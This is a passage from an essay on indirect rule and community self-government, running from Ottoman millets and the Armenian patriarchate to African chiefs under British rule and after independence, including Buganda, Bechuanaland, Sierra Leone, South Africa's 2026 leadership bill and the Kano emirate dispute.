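Leaders could use these powers against their own dissenters. In the 1830s American missionaries began to win followers among the Armenians of Istanbul. The Armenian patriarch, Matteos, excommunicated the Protestants in 1846 and told other Armenians to avoid them. Guilds expelled Protestant craftsmen, landlords evicted Protestant families, and some bakers would not sell them bread. The excommunicated Protestants also had nobody to certify their identity to the state.

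The Protestants founded their own church that summer. With the British ambassador's help, they won recognition as a separate community in 1847 and a charter from the sultan in 1850. But they gained their freedom by becoming another official religious community, and an Armenian who wanted to belong to no such community still had nowhere to register a marriage.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka used the Ottoman case in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) to separate two ideas that liberals often treat as one. A state can tolerate several religions by letting each govern its members, or it can let every person choose, question and abandon a religion. The Ottomans did the first without the second, and he called the result "a federation of theocracies". His argument runs as follows:

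1. The Ottoman communities had real protection from the majority's religion.
2. Their leaders could still restrict what their own members believed and did.
3. Toleration between groups can therefore exist without freedom of conscience for individuals.
4. So a liberal who wants individual freedom has to defend it directly, because an appeal to toleration will not be enough.

Kymlicka accepts rights that protect a minority from outsiders, such as language or land rights, but generally opposes letting a group suppress dissent among its members.

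Fujinami (2023), in *Legal pluralism for whose sake*, criticizes theorists such as Kymlicka for taking the millet system for granted when Ottoman historians have long doubted that it existed. The historical objection is good, since Kymlicka describes a more uniform system than the sultans ever ran. It weakens his philosophical point less, because the example of the Armenian Protestants is enough to support it.

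Christians could escape their leaders' authority by going to the kadi or converting to Islam, but Muslims who left Islam risked execution. In 1844, after the beheading of an Armenian who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity, British pressure led the government to promise to stop such executions.

### Equal subjects in separate communities

Sultan Abdülmecid's decree of 1839 promised security of life, honour and property, fair taxes and public trials to subjects of every religion. A second decree, in 1856, promised non-Muslims equal access to schools and government posts, and equal treatment in taxation. The government abolished the poll tax at about the same time, but replaced it with a fee for exemption from military service, so most non-Muslim men went on paying. The government did not begin conscripting them until 1909.

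The 1856 decree also confirmed the communities' religious privileges, which kept family law separate although equal citizenship required one law for everyone. Fujinami writes that the reforms guaranteed these privileges "or rather invented" them, because the patriarchs' rights had varied so much before. The encyclopedia article *Millet System* also says the reforms largely created the system in its familiar form.

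The decree told each community to reform its own administration, and the government approved written constitutions for all three. The constitutions brought laymen into bodies that clergy and a few rich men had dominated.

| Community | Constitution | Main body | Clergy | Laymen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek Orthodox | 1860–62 | Mixed council | 4 | 8 |
| Armenian | 1863 | General assembly | 20 | 120 |
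| Jewish | 1865 | General assembly | 20 | 60 |

Armenian guildsmen and young men educated in Europe had pressed for this change against the bankers who had long controlled the patriarchate. The assembly elected the patriarch, though the sultan still had to confirm him. This made Armenian leaders somewhat more accountable to their community, but unevenly. Istanbul's Armenians chose 80 of the 120 lay members, while most Armenians lived in the provinces, many as peasants in the east.

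The government favoured laymen partly because it increasingly suspected the clergy of giving foreign powers an excuse to interfere. It had introduced lay headmen in Istanbul in 1829, and they later gave officials a way to deal with non-Muslims without going through the clergy (Ueno 2022, *In Pursuit of Laicized Urban Administration*).

Community leaders resisted any loss of their privileges, and the story of 1453 helped them. In 1882 the Greek lawyer Miltiadis Karavokiros published a dictionary of Ottoman law and gave almost an eighth of it to the entry "rights". He claimed that every sultan since Mehmed II had recognised the rights of the Greeks. Fujinami calls this claim anachronistic because Karavokiros relied on charters from the mid-nineteenth century.

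The constitutions did not settle who belonged to which community, either. The system was based on religion, but it was beginning to divide people by nationality. Many Bulgarians resented Greek bishops and the use of Greek in church, and in 1870 the sultan recognised a separate Bulgarian church. Two years later the patriarchate declared the new church's followers schismatics.

### The destruction of the Armenian community

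The Armenian assembly could run schools but had no power to protect Armenian villages. In 1872 it sent the government a report on the violence and illegal taxes that Armenians suffered in the eastern provinces, often at the hands of Kurdish chiefs and local officials, but little changed. After Russia defeated the empire in 1878, the Treaty of Berlin made the sultan promise reforms in these provinces under the supervision of the European powers. The powers did not enforce the promise, and their interest made the sultan more suspicious of the Armenians.

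Between 1894 and 1896, soldiers, Kurdish irregulars and local crowds massacred Armenians across the eastern provinces and in Istanbul. Estimates of the death toll range from under 100,000 to about 300,000. Patriarch Matteos Izmirlian protested, and in 1896 the government forced him out and exiled him to Jerusalem.

In April 1915, during the First World War, the government arrested more than 200 Armenian politicians, writers and clergy in Istanbul, and later killed most of them. It deported Armenians from Anatolia towards the Syrian desert. Soldiers and irregular forces massacred many on the way, and hunger and disease killed many more. Most estimates of the deaths fall between 600,000 and 1.5 million. Historians widely regard this as genocide, a term the Turkish government rejects. Patriarch Zaven appealed to ministers without success. In 1916 the government cancelled the constitution of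 1863 and exiled him.

The Armenians had one of the most developed systems of self-government in the empire, but all of it depended on the state's permission, and they had no armed force to defend it. The community's institutions did not cause the genocide, which had more direct causes in war, fear of Russia and the ruling party's nationalism.

### Religious family courts in Lebanon and Israel

Turkey ended religious family law when it adopted a civil code in 1926. Such law survived in several former Ottoman provinces because the French and British, who took them over after the First World War, left marriage and divorce largely to religious courts. In Jerusalem, the British inherited a rabbinical system that Ottoman law had already recognised. Westreich's *Jewish Judicial Autonomy in Nineteenth Century Jerusalem* describes that system's official Sephardic court.

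Lebanon now recognises 18 religious communities, which have 15 separate family laws between them. After a divorce, a Shia mother usually loses custody of a son at two and a daughter at seven, while a Greek Orthodox mother can normally keep them until they are 14 and 15. Lebanon has no general civil marriage law, so couples who want a civil wedding often fly to Cyprus, and the state recognises the marriage when they return. Unlike Ottoman Christians, a Maronite Catholic who cannot get a divorce from her own church's court cannot simply take the case to a Muslim judge, and some people change religion to escape a marriage.

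Israel also leaves marriage and divorce to religious courts, with separate ones for Jews, Muslims, Druze and the recognised Christian churches. Its sharia courts still apply an Ottoman family law of 1917. In the rabbinical courts, a wife normally needs her husband's consent to divorce. The judges can jail a man who refuses, but some women still wait for years. Couples can avoid a religious wedding by marrying abroad, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the registration of couples who had married by video link through officials in Utah. If both spouses are Jewish, however, they must still divorce in a rabbinical court.

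## When could local rulers protect their people?

A local ruler could resist an empire more easily if it needed his cooperation or if he had supporters in its capital. He had more reason to use that leverage to protect his people if they could leave him or if rivals wanted his office. The Armenian patriarch appealed to Ottoman ministers in 1915, but he had nothing they needed. Some African rulers were in a stronger position.

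### Buganda's bargain of 1900

Buganda, a kingdom on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, was unusually useful to the British. Its armies fought beside them against the neighbouring kingdom of Bunyoro in the 1890s. In 1897 its chiefs helped defeat a mutiny by the protectorate's Sudanese soldiers and a revolt by Mwanga, their own *kabaka* (king). The British replaced Mwanga with his infant son and made three chiefs regents.

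Sir Harry Johnston arrived at the end of 1899 to put the protectorate's government and finances in order. He wanted the Crown to take all uncultivated land. According to The Citizen Report's *The 1900 Buganda Agreement* (2022), the chiefs questioned every part of his proposals, and he had to give up the demand for uncultivated land. *The Uganda Agreement of 1900*, which uses an older name for Buganda, divided an estimated 19,600 square miles as follows:

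| Recipient | Square miles |
|---|---|
| British government, including forests | 10,550 |
| 1,000 chiefs and other landowners | 8,000 |
| The king and his relatives | 498 |
| Twenty county chiefs | 320 |
| The three regents | 96 |
| Missionary societies | 92 |
| Two other chiefs | 44 |

The regents signed on behalf of the king, who was three years old. Each of them received 16 square miles as private property and another 16 that went with his office. They also shared £600 for giving up control of the land in the first row. The Lukiko, the kingdom's council, decided who had a valid claim to the 8,000 square miles. It consisted of ministers, county chiefs and notables the king appointed, so peasants had no representative. Peasants who lived on the new private estates became tenants. Land that peasants had settled without a grant from the king or a chief went to the Crown.

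Ordinary people gained some protection from new taxes. They paid four shillings a year for each dwelling, and Britain could not add another internal tax without the consent of the king, who had to follow the majority in the Lukiko. Nigerian emirs had no such veto. But villages still had to supply one road worker for every three huts, for up to a month a year. The chiefs could ask for higher salaries if the hut and gun taxes brought in more than £45,000 two years in a row, which gave them a reason to collect thoroughly.

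According to Country Studies' *The Colonial Era*, the chiefs, now landlords, quickly saw the advantages of cotton, whose exports rose from £200 in 1905 to £52,000 in 1908. Tenants also earned money from cotton, but their landlords demanded a growing share of it. The colonial government limited rents in 1927 through a law it pressed on a Lukiko full of landlords.

Britain's need for cooperation had therefore given the chiefs bargaining power, which they used mainly for themselves. Peasants may still have benefited indirectly. Because Africans held so much of the land, Buganda attracted few European settlers of the kind who took over large parts of Kenya.

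The British needed local cooperation but could sometimes get it from another ruler, so a ruler was much safer if they could find nobody to replace him. Bolt and Gardner note that when Asante resisted British rule, the British gave territory and authority to its rivals. The British also tried to revive Oyo's supremacy, partly because Ibadan was uncooperative.

### The king's exile, 1953–55

By 1953 the British had enough troops in Uganda to manage without Buganda's armies. That year the Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, mentioned in a speech that Britain's East African territories might one day form a federation. Many Baganda, the people of Buganda, feared that Kenya's white settlers would dominate it. In August the kabaka, Mutesa II, wrote to the governor, Andrew Cohen, opposing the idea. He also asked Britain to set a date for Buganda's independence and to transfer its affairs from the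 Colonial Office to the Foreign Office.

Lyttelton gave assurances about federation that satisfied Mutesa, but refused to separate Buganda from the rest of Uganda. Mutesa would not give way and said he would not nominate Buganda's members of the protectorate's Legislative Council. Cohen had five long meetings with him in six weeks, according to Hansard's report of 30 November 1953. That morning Cohen gave him a last chance, then withdrew recognition and flew him to England. Lyttelton told Parliament that Mutesa had broken his duty under the 1900 Agreement to cooperate loyally. He called the decision final and said he hoped the Lukiko would elect a more cooperative king.

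The Lukiko would not elect anyone else, and some Baganda went to court. Members of Parliament debated the deposition two days after it happened. The rulers of three districts in western Uganda wrote to support Mutesa early in 1954, but Lyttelton repeated that the decision was final.

In November 1954 Uganda's Chief Justice rejected the plaintiffs' claims. He thought that Mutesa's conduct had justified action under the 1900 Agreement but that Britain had relied on the wrong article. The new Colonial Secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, then announced that the Lukiko could choose between Mutesa and a new king, provided it first accepted a new constitution for Buganda. According to Hansard for 16 November, he objected to the phrase "change of policy" and said that the situation had changed.

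The court ruling gave the government a dignified way to back down, but did not oblige it to let Mutesa return. Critics in Parliament had objected from the first day, but ministers had resisted them for a year. The lack of a replacement king probably mattered more than either. Cohen could exile Mutesa, but he couldn't make the Lukiko choose another king, and a king the Baganda rejected would have been little use to him.

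Mutesa came home on 17 October 1955 and signed the new agreement the next day. In its report for that year, the Government of Uganda said the agreement would raise him "above the turmoil and danger of political conflict". In practice, ministers would run Buganda's affairs and take the blame for mistakes. Buganda remained part of Uganda and sent members to the Legislative Council, as Cohen had wanted. Buganda's government also took over some schools, medical services and agricultural work from the protectorate.

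The Baganda got their king back and retained the promise on federation that Mutesa had won before his exile. Africans also gained seats in the Legislative Council, going from 20 of 56 to 30 of 60. But this reform covered all of Uganda and was partly under way before the crisis, so Mutesa deserves only some of the credit.

Many chiefs were worse off after the king's return. Newspapers accused some of them of not working for it, and in the following weeks people violently attacked several of these "traitors" while others resigned. For once the chiefs had to fear the people below them, but because of disloyalty to the king rather than high rents or harsh tax collection.

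### Three chiefs in London

In 1895 Khama III of the Ngwato, Sebele I of the Kwena and Bathoen I of the Ngwaketse travelled to London from Bechuanaland, now Botswana. The three rulers went to oppose Britain's plan to hand their protectorate to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, which had conquered the neighbouring Ndebele kingdom two years earlier.

The historian Neil Parsons recounts their journey in *King Khama, Emperor Joe, and the Great White Queen* (1998). They toured Britain with a missionary, W. C. Willoughby, and spoke in chapels and town halls. Khama appealed strongly to these audiences because he was a Christian who had banned European liquor in his country. Their supporters sent petitions to the Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain. In November Chamberlain agreed that the three chiefs could stay under the Crown and go on ruling their people. In return they gave up a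 strip of land for Rhodes's railway and accepted a hut tax.

The chiefs were also lucky. Within weeks, company forces invaded the Transvaal, a Boer republic, from a base in Bechuanaland. The failure of this attack, the Jameson Raid, disgraced Rhodes, and Britain abandoned the plan to transfer the rest of the protectorate.

In Bechuanaland, the Tswana chiefs and their people wanted much the same thing, because rule by the British South Africa Company would have threatened both the chiefs' authority and the people's land. White settlers took much of the best land in Southern Rhodesia, which the company governed, while the Tswana peoples kept most of theirs.

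Envoys from Asante also spent much of the same year in London, trying to prevent a British takeover, but the Colonial Office refused to recognise them. In January 1896 British troops occupied Kumasi, the Asante capital, and arrested the king, Prempeh. British traders wanted access to Asante, and officials feared that France might get there first. The Tswana chiefs, by contrast, had missionaries and temperance campaigners to speak for them, and they were asking for British protection to continue, which Chamberlain could grant without giving up much.

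### Tshekedi Khama's lawsuit

Khama's son Tshekedi, regent of the Ngwato, later tried to defend the chiefs' position in court. At the start of 1935 Britain issued two proclamations for Bechuanaland. One required chiefs to work with formal councils, and the other replaced the chief's court with small, fixed tribunals. Officials thought these changes would restrain autocratic chiefs. Tshekedi objected that the Tswana already had the *kgotla*, an open assembly where men could question the chief and take part in hearing cases.

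Tshekedi and Bathoen II of the Ngwaketse sought to sue the High Commissioner, Britain's senior official for the territory. The Bechuanaland Protectorate's Native Administration Proclamation (1935) relied on an Order in Council of 1891, which gave the High Commissioner his powers. Tshekedi argued that the proclamations went beyond those powers and broke agreements that Queen Victoria's ministers had made with the chiefs of his father's time. Hansard's report of 17 December 1935 shows that the government allowed the case to proceed, although ministers insisted that officials had already revised the text to meet the chiefs' objections.

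In 1936 the court accepted that the proclamations changed Tswana custom, but ruled against Tshekedi because the High Commissioner had the power to change it. The new system worked badly without the chiefs' help, however, and in 1943 the government replaced the proclamations with milder ones after consulting them. As in Buganda, Africans lost the case but still won much of what they wanted because officials could not easily govern without them.

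It is less clear that Tshekedi's subjects won anything. The *kgotla* gave men a way to criticise a chief, though women had little voice in it. But Tshekedi could be harsh with opponents. In 1926, after members of the Ratshosa family shot and wounded him, he had their houses burned down. *Punishment Rights*, a newspaper report from London, describes how a magistrate supported him, an appeal court reversed the decision, and the dispute then went to the Privy Council. The Privy Council found in his favour. A chief who successfully defended custom against the British could therefore be defending his right to punish his own people.

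### Did freedom from officials help local government?

Few disputes reached London, and a chief's freedom usually depended on more ordinary matters, such as whether he or a British officer drew up the budget. Bolt and Gardner looked for the effects of this in local tax records from Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Kenya and Nyasaland around 1948. Their main statistical comparison covers 189 native treasuries, which collected an average of 39 pence per person.

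Some areas were richer than others, so Bolt and Gardner allowed for cash crops, railway stations, distance from large cities and differences between colonies. Native Authorities that set their own budgets still collected about 17 pence more per person than those whose budgets a British officer set or helped to set. Revenue was about 12 pence higher where chiefs were chosen according to custom.

British officials' opinion of a state could affect its income too. In Nigeria they classified Native Authorities as "organised" or "unorganised", and let the organised ones keep more of the tax they collected and decide more freely how to spend it.

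Chiefs' freedom and the money they raised probably each increased the other. According to a 1937 government memorandum in Nyasaland, officials would not transfer a service to a Native Authority until its budget could pay for it, so chiefs who raised more money could gain more freedom.

More revenue did not necessarily help taxpayers. The local council in North Kavirondo, Kenya, spent about 30 per cent of its 1947 budget on education and 9 per cent on administration. Mlange, in Nyasaland, spent 47 per cent on administration, and the British officer there complained that this left little for anything else.

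The study gives only weak support to the idea that accountable chiefs raised more money. Chiefs with a council collected about 13 pence more per person than councils alone, but chiefs without a council also collected 11 pence more. In the Gold Coast, people had removed a chief in two-thirds of the Native Authorities, while the Kenyan surveys recorded no removals. But across the four colonies, revenue did not clearly differ between places where people could remove their chief and places where they could not.

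### Could people leave a bad chief?

Chiefs in late precolonial West Africa lost income when their followers left. *African Chiefs* compares their chiefdoms to clubs whose members pay for services such as protection and justice.

Suppose 200 households each gave a chief ten baskets of grain a year, 2,000 in all. If he raised the demand to 15 baskets and 80 households left, the remaining 120 would give him only 1,800. But if a colonial government made all 200 households stay and meet the demand, he would receive 3,000.

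According to *African Chiefs*, British rule also "softened" the chiefs' budgets. In economics, an organisation has a soft budget if someone else will rescue it when it runs short of money. A bad chief could count on the colonial government to rescue him, because it had an interest in keeping him in office.

However, the risk of people leaving gave a chief a reason to treat them better only if he bore the loss when they went. Under Belgian rule, large numbers of Rwandans went to work in Buganda, partly to escape taxes and forced labour. Their chiefs kept Belgian support and still had to meet their quotas, so, as in the French colonies, the burden grew heavier for those who stayed.

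People could sometimes escape a leader's authority without moving, as Orthodox wives did when they took divorce cases to Islamic judges. But a farmer who wanted to escape usually had to give up his land and start again elsewhere, so leaving was a poor remedy for ordinary injustice.

### Rival families in Sierra Leone

Competition for the chief's office could give people some protection even if they stayed. Acemoglu, Reed and Robinson's *Chiefs* (2014) tests this in Sierra Leone, where Britain declared a protectorate over the interior in 1896 and made paramount chiefs the only local government. A council of local notables elects each paramount chief for life from the "ruling families" that the British originally recognised. This system survived independence, and elected local councils did not return until 2004.

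In 2011 the researchers asked elders in all 149 chieftaincies to name the ruling families and recount their history. They used the number of families to measure competition. Where there was only one family, a chief had little reason to fear that it would lose the office. Where there were seven or eight, a candidate had to build alliances, and an unpopular chief's family might lose the next election.

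They then compared areas in the bottom quarter, which had an average of 1.8 families, with those in the top quarter, which had 7.7. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one went with:

- literacy and school attainment about 7 percentage points higher (37 per cent of people were literate overall);
- employment outside farming 2.3 points higher, from a base of 11 per cent;
- healthier children, more household possessions and better housing.

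Land may explain part of the difference. Chiefs with fewer rivals had more say over whether someone could farm or sell a plot, especially if that person came from outside the chiefdom.

Acemoglu and colleagues used British tax assessments from the 1890s to check whether more prosperous places had more ruling families to begin with, and found no relationship. Histories of six chieftaincies also suggested that the number of families often depended on accidents, such as whether a family had a male heir or how many leaders an invading war party had. The results held after they allowed for ethnicity and geography. But they relied on what elders remembered in 2011, and a powerful chief might have pushed a rival family out of public memory. In that case, having few families would partly be a result of his power.

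People in places with fewer ruling families also viewed the chief's authority more favourably. They attended more community meetings, joined more groups and did more work together. This is puzzling because researchers often treat such activity as a sign that citizens can hold leaders to account.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that powerful chiefs had taken control of community life. If a farmer needed the chief's help to get land, it made sense to attend his meetings and stay on good terms with him. One chief, asked whether he could sway how his people voted, replied, "if I say left they go left." The explanation is plausible, but the surveys cannot show why each person respected the chief, and some may have been afraid to criticise him. Either way, a ruler's popularity, including Mutesa's, is poor evidence that he protects his people.

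Rivalry could also make a government worse. In Zaria, an emirate in northern Nigeria, several dynasties competed for the throne. The anthropologist M. G. Smith described in *Government in Zazzau* (1960) how new rulers removed their rivals' supporters and gave the posts to their own relatives and followers. An official who expected to lose his post when the emir died had good reason to take what he could before then. The Sultan of Sokoto made the final choice of emir before the conquest, and the British governor did so afterwards, so a candidate needed a superior's favour more than the villagers' support. Candidates in Sierra Leone needed votes from local notables, which may be why competition worked better there.

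## What became of the chiefs after independence?

At independence, the power to recognise and dismiss chiefs passed from colonial governors to African politicians, many of whom led parties that competed with the chiefs for rural support. These politicians could abolish the chiefs' offices, limit their powers or use the chiefs much as the colonial governments had.

### Five countries, five choices

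Guinea abolished its canton chiefs at the end of 1957, when it was still a French territory with limited self-government. The chiefs had collected taxes and chosen men for forced labour, and Sékou Touré's party had won over many villagers by attacking the chiefs. In September 1958, France asked its African territories to vote on a new constitution that would keep them tied to France, and about 95 per cent of Guinea's voters said no. In Niger, chiefs still held office and helped the French win a yes vote. After Guinea's independence, Touré ruled as a dictator through his party's local committees, which is close to what Mamdani called centralized despotism.

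Julius Nyerere, the son of a chief, ended the chiefs' official powers in Tanganyika in 1963. District councils replaced the Native Authorities that Cameron had set up in the 1920s. Some chiefs found other public posts, including Adam Sapi Mkwawa, chief of the Hehe, who became speaker of the national parliament.

Ghana kept its chiefs but changed who controlled them. In the late 1950s Kwame Nkrumah's government used its power of recognition to reward chiefs who supported it and remove those who did not. The 1992 constitution forbids Parliament to give anyone that power. Chiefs have their own regional and national houses, which settle disputes over who should be chief but cannot pass laws. A chief who wants to stand for Parliament must give up his office.

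In Botswana, the first president, Seretse Khama, was heir to the Ngwato chieftaincy that his uncle Tshekedi had held as regent. His government let the chiefs keep their courts and gave them an advisory house. But a 1968 law put new land boards, instead of the chiefs, in charge of allotting land, so a farmer who had quarrelled with his chief could still get a field.

Uganda abolished its kingdoms and later restored most of them. Mutesa II, the kabaka (king) of Buganda, whom Britain had exiled and then returned, became the country's ceremonial president in 1963. Three years later the prime minister, Milton Obote, sent troops to attack Mutesa's palace, and Mutesa fled to Britain. The 1967 constitution abolished the kingdoms. Yoweri Museveni's government restored most of them in 1993, and Mutesa's son became kabaka. Under the 1995 constitution he is a "cultural leader" who cannot govern, tax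 or join party politics. He still has many supporters, and when the government stopped him from visiting part of his kingdom in 2009, riots broke out and more than two dozen people died.

### How much of the old order survived?

In *Traditional institutions in Africa* (2023), Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon tested whether peoples who had complex governments before colonial rule still have complex traditional institutions. They took the precolonial data from the anthropologist George Murdock's atlas, which counts the levels of authority each people had above the local community. They then combined answers from a 2016–2017 survey, in which 1,122 experts, mostly anthropologists, described the leaders, councils, courts and duties of 746 African groups, into an index of present-day complexity. They matched the two sources by language.

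Within the same country, the present-day index was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher for each extra level of precolonial authority. The gap between peoples with no authority above the village and those with a state was therefore about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But nearly all of this difference came from former British colonies.

| Does precolonial complexity predict this today? | Former British colonies (282 groups) | Former French colonies (161 groups) |
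|---|---|---|
| Overall complexity | Yes | No |
| Levels of traditional authority | Yes, less clearly after allowing for other differences | Not clearly |
| Range of institutions and duties | Yes | No |
| Importance in people's daily lives | Yes | No |
| Importance in national politics | Not clearly | Not clearly |

The difference between the empires was statistically clear for the range of institutions and duties and for importance in daily life, but not for the levels of authority. Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon had expected this, because a family can revive an old title long after its courts and councils have stopped working. Rwanda's royal line, for example, named a new king in exile in 2017, although the monarchy has not governed since 1961. The Lozi kingdom in Zambia kept much more. Britain had left it wide powers over land and justice, and it survived the independent government's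 attempts to reduce it to "folklore".

Governments after independence may have caused some of the difference. Constitutions in former British colonies do more to recognise and regulate traditional leaders, so the survey partly measures the decisions of people like Nkrumah and Museveni. Centralised peoples in former French colonies were less likely to appear in the modern data, perhaps because their institutions had disappeared, though the main results held when Neupert-Wentz and Müller-Crepon checked for this. The index also doesn't measure whom a chief answers to, so a council that restrains a chief could get the same score as one he has filled with his friends.

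### South Africa's homelands

While nationalists elsewhere were planning to weaken the chiefs, South Africa's white government strengthened them. Under the Bantu Authorities Act of 1951, each chief and his councillors formed a "tribal authority", with regional and territorial authorities above it. The government could already appoint and depose chiefs under a 1927 law. It now needed them to enforce unpopular policies, such as moving families into planned villages and reducing their herds. In 1952 it deposed Albert Luthuli, an elected chief in Natal, because he refused to leave the African National Congress. In 1960 people in Pondoland, on the east coast, burned the homes of chiefs who cooperated with the government, and police killed eleven people at a meeting on Ngquza Hill.

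In 1959 the South African government began turning the territorial authorities into "homelands", which it claimed would become separate African nations. There were eventually ten, covering about 13 per cent of the country's land. The first, Transkei, held an election in 1963. Most of the 45 elected members opposed the homeland policy, but 64 chiefs also sat in the legislature by right. With their support Kaiser Matanzima, a chief who favoured the policy, became chief minister by 54 votes to 49. The government later declared Transkei and three other homelands independent and took away their people's South African citizenship. No other country recognised their independence.

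The homelands rejoined South Africa in 1994, and the 1996 constitution recognised traditional leadership. A 2003 law let the old tribal authorities continue as "traditional councils" if residents elected 40 per cent of the members and women held a third of the seats. Many councils missed the deadlines for these changes. A 2004 law would have let the councils administer communal land, but the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2010 because Parliament had used the wrong procedure for a law that affected the provinces.

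### The court case against the 2019 Act

The next major law was the Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Act of 2019. According to SAnews' *National Assembly passes Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2019), it was meant to combine the existing laws and, for the first time, recognise the leaders of the Khoi-San, the descendants of southern Africa's early herders and hunter-gatherers. The responsible ministry said "extensive public hearings" had taken place.

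Some of the rural people affected by the Act disagreed. Constance Mogale, who coordinated an alliance of activists from the former homelands, challenged it in court, together with a land rights organisation and two members of rural communities. On 30 May 2023 the judges unanimously declared the Act invalid because Parliament had "overwhelmingly failed in facilitating public participation", as Broughton (2023) reported in *Not enough public participation*. They did not decide whether the chiefs' powers were constitutional. They gave Parliament two years to pass the law again properly and left the Act in force until then.

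Parliament missed the deadline, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa extended it to 29 May 2027 despite seeing "a lack of political motivation". The court said the minister was unsure for almost two months whether his department had to act. The replacement was not among the priority bills before the 2024 election. After the cabinet approved it, officials discovered that they had to publish it for comment first. The activists reluctantly supported the extension, because a sudden end to the Act could have undone the appointments of existing leaders and the new Khoi-San bodies. They also wanted the government to report its progress to the court, but the court's order did not require this.

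### The replacement bill in 2026

The government tabled the *Traditional and Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026) on 21 April 2026. Parliament of South Africa (2026) described it as "substantially the same as the 2019 Act". Under the bill, the royal family names a new hereditary leader according to custom. The President then decides whether to recognise a king or queen, while the Premier, who heads the provincial government, recognises lesser leaders. Similarly, in northern Nigeria, custom determined the candidate and the British Governor confirmed him. The South African bill also provides for up to three years in prison for anyone who falsely claims to be a recognised leader.

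The chief would select 60 per cent of the traditional council, with the agreement of a small group from the royal family, and residents would elect the other 40 per cent, too few to outvote the chief's choices. Around 1950, chiefs' appointees were the largest group on only 12 per cent of the councils that Bolt and colleagues studied in British Africa. The comparison is not exact, since some of the chief's choices in South Africa would be headmen with their own standing. Still, a democratic government is proposing to give chiefs more control over council membership than they had on most late colonial councils.

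Women would normally have to make up half of each council, although the Premier could lower this share. In November 2026, four state watchdog bodies held a conference on the subject of women traditional leaders. SAnews' *Four Chapter 9 institutions convene conference on women traditional leaders* (2026) reported that women still faced systemic discrimination within traditional leadership structures. African Law Matters' *In Peril* argued that the 2024 draft of the bill still threatened rural democracy and the land rights of people without title deeds.

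Parliament accepted written comments on the bill until 14 August 2026, according to acts.co.za's *Traditional & Khoi-San Leadership Bill* (2026). The court's deadline is only about 13 months after the bill's introduction. Bills that affect the provinces, as this one does, took an average of 34 months in the previous Parliament, according to allAfrica's *Cogta Committee to Set Out Next Steps for Processing Coalitions Bill*. If Parliament rushes the hearings to meet the deadline, it could give opponents grounds for the same legal challenge.

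### Two emirs in Kano

In northern Nigeria, Lugard's power to confirm and depose emirs now belongs to elected state governors. The northern regional government used it in 1963 to force out the Emir of Kano, Muhammadu Sanusi I. His grandson, Muhammadu Sanusi II, a former head of Nigeria's central bank, became emir in 2014 with the support of the governor, Rabiu Kwankwaso. The next governor, Abdullahi Ganduje, fell out with Sanusi, who had criticised his government. Ganduje divided the emirate into five in 2019, then deposed Sanusi the following year for insubordination and appointed Aminu Ado Bayero, from another branch of the same family.

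Kwankwaso's ally Abba Kabir Yusuf won the governorship in 2023. On 23 May 2024 he signed a new emirate law and announced Sanusi's return, as reported in Quick News Africa's *Kano Gov Announces Return Of Sanusi As Emir*. Bayero refused to give up his claim and moved into another palace in the city, where federal police guarded him. Federal and state courts issued conflicting orders. In January 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that the federal court had no authority over a chieftaincy dispute, but the litigation continued.

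Yusuf has since joined the APC, the party of President Bola Tinubu and of Ganduje, according to Sorondinki (2026) in *Group Urges NJC to Probe Kano Governor’s Interview on Supreme Court Judgment*. The dispute between the emirs continued. In September 2026, after Bayero unexpectedly appeared in public, the state government restricted durbars, the horseback processions in which emirs display their authority (Maishanu, 2026, *Kano govt restricts durbar after former emir Bayero's public appearance*). On 1 October Sanusi, riding a white horse, led hundreds of supporters to an Independence Day event that the governor attended. One of Bayero's counsellors threatened to hold a full durbar in reply. The next day the police commissioner warned that both emirs could be arrested, according to Legit.ng's *Kano Joint Security Forces Threaten to Arrest Emirs Sanusi II and Bayero*.

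Kano's voters can remove the governor but have no direct say in who becomes emir. An emir who wants to keep his throne still has to please the government above him, as emirs did under Lugard, but he no longer deals with a single superior. Sanusi and Bayero have both been able to wait for a change of governor or find allies in the courts and the federal government, which a deposed emir could hardly do in 1903.

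### Do unelected chiefs help or obstruct democracy?

The political scientist Kate Baldwin argues in *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* (2016) that unelected chiefs can help elected governments serve rural people. An MP may have money for a school but no way to get villagers to contribute bricks and labour. A chief can organise them, and he has a reason to, because he expects to live there and hold office for life, while the MP may be out of office after the next election.

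Her evidence comes mainly from Zambia, where she combined surveys with records of local projects. Communities received more when their chief had close ties to their MP, and projects suffered after a chief died. The second finding is stronger evidence that chiefs themselves made a difference, because the timing of a death usually has little to do with how well a village was already doing.

In *Democracy Compromised* (2005), the South African sociologist Lungisile Ntsebeza argues, by contrast, that rural people cannot be full citizens as long as they live under hereditary leaders they did not choose and cannot remove. He used archives and interviews to study Xhalanga, a district in the former Transkei where many people had resisted the tribal authorities of the 1950s and 1960s. After 1994 residents could vote for local councillors, but they still had to go to chiefs and headmen for land. This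 made it risky to oppose a chief, despite their rights under the constitution.

Xhalanga is only one district, and its history of resistance may make it unusual. But the 2026 bill makes elected members a minority on every traditional council, which suggests that Ntsebeza's concern applies well beyond Xhalanga. Baldwin's argument depends on a chief feeling secure, and an Emir of Kano who might lose his throne after the next election has less reason to plan for the long term. Security alone is not enough, however. Paramount chiefs in Sierra Leone hold office for life, yet Acemoglu and colleagues found less schooling where their families faced few rivals.

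Baldwin and Ntsebeza also measured different things. A chief might help his village get a classroom and still refuse land to a family that opposed him. Baldwin's project records would show the classroom but not the refusal. Ntsebeza could learn of the refusal through interviews, but could not establish from them whether the village would have got its classroom without a chief.

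## What lasting effects of indirect rule can be measured?

A region that an empire ruled through princes or chiefs may have better schools today, or more respect for chiefs, than a region it governed directly. The form of rule may not be the reason, because empires did not choose at random where to rule indirectly. Britain tended to keep African rulers who were already strong, and in India it annexed land likely to yield more revenue. The regions might have differed today even if they had all been governed in the same way.

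Simple comparisons between directly and indirectly ruled areas can mislead. In India, Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, found that the districts Britain had annexed received about 1,500 millimetres of rain a year, while those in the princely states received less than 1,100. The annexed districts also had higher crop yields after independence, even when she allowed for rainfall, soil and other geography. This was probably because Britain had taken the better farmland, rather than because its rule improved agriculture.

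### How researchers look for a fair comparison

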